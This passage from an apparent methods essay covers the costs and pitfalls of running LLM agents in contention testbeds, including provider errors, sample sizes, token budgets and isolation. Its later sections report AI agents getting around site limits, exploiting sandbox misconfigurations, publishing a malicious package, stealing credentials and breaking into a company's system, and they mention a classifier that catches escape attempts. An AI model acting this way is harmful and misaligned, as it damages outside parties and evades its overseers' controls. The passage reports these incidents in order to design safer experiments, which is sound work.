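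Experimenters can at least measure how often agents suspect a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four models could distinguish evaluations from real deployment. AISI's researchers summarised tasks from their own everyday use of Claude Code and ran them through a simulated environment. A model that is suspicious even of these real tasks is probably reacting to the environment, while one that is suspicious only of invented tasks is probably reacting to the tasks. A testbed for contention could do the same with a real team's queue of jobs, and record how often agents suspect a test in each of the ten conditions.

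## What realism costs in control, repeatability, money and safety

The ten-condition experiment would be cheap if every condition were a game described in text. Working servers and command lines make each episode far more expensive and harder to repeat, and agents on a live service can harm people outside the experiment.

### How a provider's limits get into the data

Every testbed also depends on its model provider's limits. If the provider refuses a call, the agent misses a move, and in the results it can look as if the agent chose not to act.

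In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, two agents buy goods from a limited supply, and neither earns anything if their combined orders exceed it. If a model call still failed after ten retries, the harness entered an order of zero. This happened only with Qwen 3.6 Plus, a model outside the main experiment. An order of zero leaves the whole supply to the other agent, so a rate limit could easily have been mistaken for generosity. The harness marked each substituted order, so the researchers were able to drop these rounds.

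The successful retries did no harm, because the game waits for both agents. But the waits before each retry start at two seconds and can reach two minutes, so ten of them take about ten minutes if each wait doubles up to that limit. In a race for places in a real queue, an agent delayed that long would lose regardless of what it decided.

Refusals can also come from the environment under test. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) gave models 70 challenges that involve breaking into AI systems. The server hosting the challenges limits how often an agent can call it, and the researchers treated its refusals as part of the test. The researchers ran most models 700 times.

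| Model | Runs with at least one refusal | Refusals per run | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.1% | 19.76 | 34.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.7% | 17.68 | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 8.00 | 20.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.4% | 4.25 | 46.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.1% | 0.01 | 0% |

Dawson and colleagues think the two Gemini 2.5 models adapted well to the limit, since they solved many challenges despite it. The table can't show this, because the number of refusals depends partly on how a model works. A model that solves a challenge quickly has less time to hit the limit, and one that never gets started may hardly call the server. Running the same model with and without the limit would measure adaptation directly.

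One model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, referred to the limit in a made-up answer it submitted, which contained the words "I will never attempt this challenge again with this rate limit", run together.

Provider errors do more damage when they affect one condition more than another. With Claude Opus 5, Paliskara and colleagues planned 500 episodes for each formation in the token-budget environment. Because of provider errors, they discarded 101 episodes from peer-to-peer teams, 16 from silent teams and none from coordinators. In three scenarios, they lost every peer-to-peer episode. A likely reason is that peer-to-peer teams make more calls, and any call can fail. These teams use 3.4 billion of the 5.4 billion tokens needed to run every formation once across the whole benchmark.

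If busy teams are more likely to hit provider errors, the remaining episodes over-represent quiet teams. Ignoring differences between scenarios, the peer-to-peer average would rise from 30% to about 44% of the optimum if all 101 missing episodes had scored 100%, and fall to about 24% if they had all scored zero. The coordinators reached 64%, so the main result, that they outperform peer-to-peer teams, holds in both cases, but their lead could be anywhere from 20 to 40 percentage points.

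This check doesn't help when most of the data is missing. In one of the conditions with a team lead, only 26 of 160 planned episodes with Claude Sonnet 5 and eight users remained. Experimenters can reduce the problem by running the conditions in a random order, so a temporary problem at the provider affects all of them. They can also rerun both episodes of a pair when either fails.

### Why an episode counts once

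If 16 agents share a server in each of 20 episodes, the experiment yields fewer than 320 independent observations, because agents in the same episode face the same shortage and react to one another. One early mistake can affect all 16.

If the outcomes of two agents in the same episode have a correlation of ρ, then n episodes with m agents each carry about as much information as

n × m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

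independent agents. The denominator is the factor by which correlated choices increased the variance in the crowding games. With ρ = 0.5, the 320 agents are worth about 38, and with ρ = 1 they are worth 20, one per episode.

Competition can also push the correlation below zero. If the server always completes eight of the 16 jobs, half the agents succeed in every episode, however they behave. An analyst who treated the 320 agents as independent would report a success rate of 50%, give or take 5.5 percentage points, although the rate can't vary. Treating each episode as one observation avoids both mistakes.

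In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) had twenty Claude Opus 4.8 agents repeatedly choose among 16 positions. One reward peaked at position 12, a separate bonus was available only at position 0, and agents also earned more for standing where their neighbours stood. Qian ran one combination of rewards eight times. The group ended up around position 12 in seven runs, with averages between 10 and 14.6, but averaged 0.3 in the eighth.

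Those eight runs contain 160 agents but only eight group outcomes. Someone who ran the experiment once and treated its 20 agents as separate observations would probably conclude that agents always go for the peak, but would have a one-in-eight chance of concluding the opposite. These agents gained by crowding together, so groups that compete for capacity may be less uniform. However, the identical agents in Ezaki and colleagues' two-server experiment also tended to move together.

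### Episodes that affect one another

Episodes that share a server or an account are not independent. Suppose two episodes run at once on an account that allows 100 requests a minute. The agents in the first can write programs and send 300 requests a minute, while the agents in the second can't write programs and send only 60. If the limiter refuses requests at random, about 17 of those 60 get through, but all 60 would if the episode ran alone. The second group then seems to have a shortage that its own agents didn't cause, so the experiment underestimates the difference between the two conditions.

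Running episodes one after another keeps them from interfering with each other while they run, but it is slow. One sequential run of all the formations in Paliskara and colleagues' benchmark takes about 370 hours, or more than 15 days. Even then, an episode can leave behind a full queue, a program that is still polling, or files that the next group finds. If episodes have to run together on shared equipment, each batch should count as one observation.

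Experiments on real services are also hard to repeat exactly. Matched seeds reproduce a simulator's random draws but not the traffic on a provider's servers. Providers change their models too. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 while Dawson and colleagues were testing it, leaving them with an average of 5.2 runs per challenge instead of ten. Qian had planned to set the models' temperature, which controls how random their answers are, but the provider rejected the setting.

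### How many tokens an answer takes

The number of episodes an experiment needs depends on how much the results vary and how small a difference the experimenter wants to detect. For paired episodes, the usual approximation is

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × s / d]²,

where s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If s is 15 percentage points and d is 10, then n = 4.2² = 17.6, or 18 pairs. The exact calculation for such a small sample gives 20.

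Opus 5 teams use an average of 46 million tokens per episode, so 18 episodes use about 0.83 billion. By comparison, a game described in text would use 128,000 tokens per episode if 16 agents each made eight decisions at 1,000 tokens per decision. The figures for the game are assumed, but they are reasonable for a short prompt and a brief answer.

| Question | Pairs needed | Tokens for the tool-based episodes | Tokens for the described games |
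|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a difference of ten points? | 18 | 0.83 billion | 2.3 million |
| Is there a difference of five points? | 71 | 3.3 billion | 9.1 million |
| Are the two versions within five points of each other? | 78 | 3.6 billion | 10 million |

The last row is the equivalence test that the argument from text requires, and it assumes a true difference of zero. All three rows assume a standard deviation of 15 points. If it were 30, each would need about four times as many pairs.

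The tool-based episodes use about 360 times as many tokens as the described games. With 0.83 billion tokens, an experimenter could run nearly 6,500 described games and, if the spread stayed the same, detect a difference of about half a point. But that precision is of little use if agents behave differently once they have tools.

The dollar cost depends mostly on caching. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra used an average of 3.77 million tokens per episode when it worked without help from another model, at a cost of $7.82. That is about $2.07 per million tokens, well below the model's listed prices of $10 for fresh input and $50 for output, because 91.5% of the tokens were cached input at $1 per million. The cached share was so high because an agent resends its whole growing history with every request.

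At the same average price, one 46-million-token episode would cost about $95, and 18 would cost about $1,700. If the provider charged the full input price for every token, the 18 episodes would cost about $8,300. These figures are rough because Opus 5 has different prices and a team may cache less of its input.

A budget based on a few successful pilot runs can be far too small. In AIRTBench, the average solved run used 8,600 tokens and the average unsolved run used 49,200, because agents kept trying until they reached the step limit.

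A limited budget can leave gaps in the data. Paliskara and colleagues planned 480 low-reasoning episodes with a Qwen coordinator in the clinic. Provider limits stopped 164 of them, about a third, and the researchers could not afford to run them again.

### A study for $138.76

A careful experiment can be cheap when the environment is simple. Qian's study cost $138.76 for 43,074 calls to Opus 4.8, which used 16.67 million input tokens and 2.13 million output tokens. The whole study used less than half as many tokens as an average team episode in Paliskara and colleagues' benchmark.

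Qian spent the first $8.76 on a small test of whether the agents responded to rewards at all. Two earlier attempts with a much smaller model had failed, and in one the agents scattered almost at random. The software would also stop making calls before the total cost passed $160.

It also stored every answer from the model, so anyone can recompute the published results at no cost and without access to the model. When Qian had to replace the computer running the study, the new one used the stored answers to replay the finished runs for free, although about three runs were partly repeated during the changeover.

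Recomputing the results shows that the analysis is correct, but it doesn't show that a new set of agents would behave the same way. Testing that would cost about another $139.

### Harm to other people

Tests on a live service can affect users who never agreed to take part. Suppose a polling program like those in Anthropic's job-queue experiment sends 1,800 requests a minute to a public service that can handle 2,000 and normally receives 1,500. Without per-user limits, the service would have to refuse about 39% of all requests, including requests from ordinary users. The danger is greater for small websites without such limits than for large model providers, which protect their other customers by limiting each account.

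Agents may also look for a way around a limit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended behaviour by Claude:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages.

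Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world effects. It also suspended live web access in its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

None of the four categories is about agents competing for capacity, but the last two involve agents that met a restriction and found a way around it. An agent that a rate limiter keeps refusing might do the same, for example by using somebody else's account or service. This would remove the shortage from the experiment, and the owner of that account or service would bear the cost.

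The cybersecurity incidents Anthropic disclosed in July were more serious. In one, Claude published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and reached 15 real systems, according to Fortune (2026). One of these was a security company's malware scanner, which Claude used to obtain the company's credentials. In another incident, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the system was not part of the exercise. None of the affected organisations had noticed before Anthropic told them, so experimenters can't infer from a lack of complaints that they have done no harm.

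They also cannot rely on the model to notice that it is on the real internet. In its September assessment of these incidents, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence of this, and that it was willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. It was fortunate that one model stopped by itself, and it did so only after it had broken in.

### Closed networks and mock services

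The most direct way to protect outsiders is to disconnect the testbed from the internet. The experimenter then has to supply everything the agents would normally download, and loses the unpredictable traffic of other users. The absence of other users may also make the agents suspect that they are being tested.

The safety of a closed network also depends on its configuration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports a search through transcripts from recent evaluations. Where the company had used its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside systems. It did find several configuration errors that models had made use of, though none led to a break-in elsewhere.

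Anthropic has therefore added a classifier to detect agents that try to escape a test or unexpectedly gain internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This protects outsiders, but it also cuts short the episodes in which agents behave most aggressively. If an experimenter discards those episodes, the results will make the groups look more peaceful than they are. Counting each stopped episode as a separate outcome would be better.

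A *mock service* is a program that imitates a real service and its limits. Agyemang and colleagues built one for HiveMind that served scripted clients, but real agents could use one too. The agents' model calls should go through a separate account with plenty of spare capacity, and the harness should label each refusal with its source. The experimenter can then set the limit exactly without making outsiders wait. But like any simulator, a mock service reproduces only the failures that its programmer knew about.

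Qian's software can replace the language model with a free stand-in. The stand-in can't show how language-model agents behave, but it lets experimenters find faults in the harness before they pay for any model calls.

### Simulated clocks

Some experiments would be impractical without a simulated clock. The jobs in Paliskara and colleagues' token-budget environment take 15 hours. The plan called for 10,000 episodes, with 20 for each combination of 25 scenarios, four formations and five models. Running them on one real cluster, at one episode per night, would take about 27 years.

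A simulated clock also keeps the provider's delays from affecting the results. The group-order environment runs in real time and closes its ordering window after 21 minutes, so the agents have less time to coordinate when the provider is slow.

A clock that counts thinking time can keep this benefit if it uses each model's normal response time, measured beforehand. Fast agents then keep their advantage, and an outage at the provider doesn't affect the outcome.

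### Recordings, resets and logs

Recorded model answers work well in a study like Qian's because its simulated environment responds identically every time. On a working server, a request may arrive a fraction of a second later than before and be refused. The agent's next prompt then differs from the recorded one, so no stored answer matches it and the rest of the episode needs new model calls. Experimenters could also replay the server's old replies, but then the agents' actions would not affect the resource. For working systems, recordings are mainly useful for checking an analysis.

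Resetting the testbed after each episode prevents one group from affecting the next. A proper reset clears the queues, ends leftover programs, restores the files and issues new credentials. A short pause is not enough, as Zhang and Wang's jammed server showed. But only the provider can reset a live service.

Resets also remove any rules or grudges that a group has developed. To test whether agents learn to share a cluster over a week, an experimenter has to treat the whole week as one episode. At 46 million tokens a night, each week would use 322 million tokens and still count as one observation.

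Finally, a testbed can log every request with its sender, the times of the request and the reply, the result, and which limiter refused it, if any. The agents' calls to their own models need to be logged in the same way. Paliskara and colleagues kept 100 token-budget episodes that had left no transcript, so nobody can check whether provider errors affected them. Detailed logs would also help explain why, in AIRTBench, Llama 3.3 70B had 15 runs with a refusal but only eight refusals in total.

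Logs record what agents do but don't prevent it, and on a live service they may contain other people's data. They should be kept on a separate machine that the agents can't reach, to protect them from agents that try to hide what they are doing.
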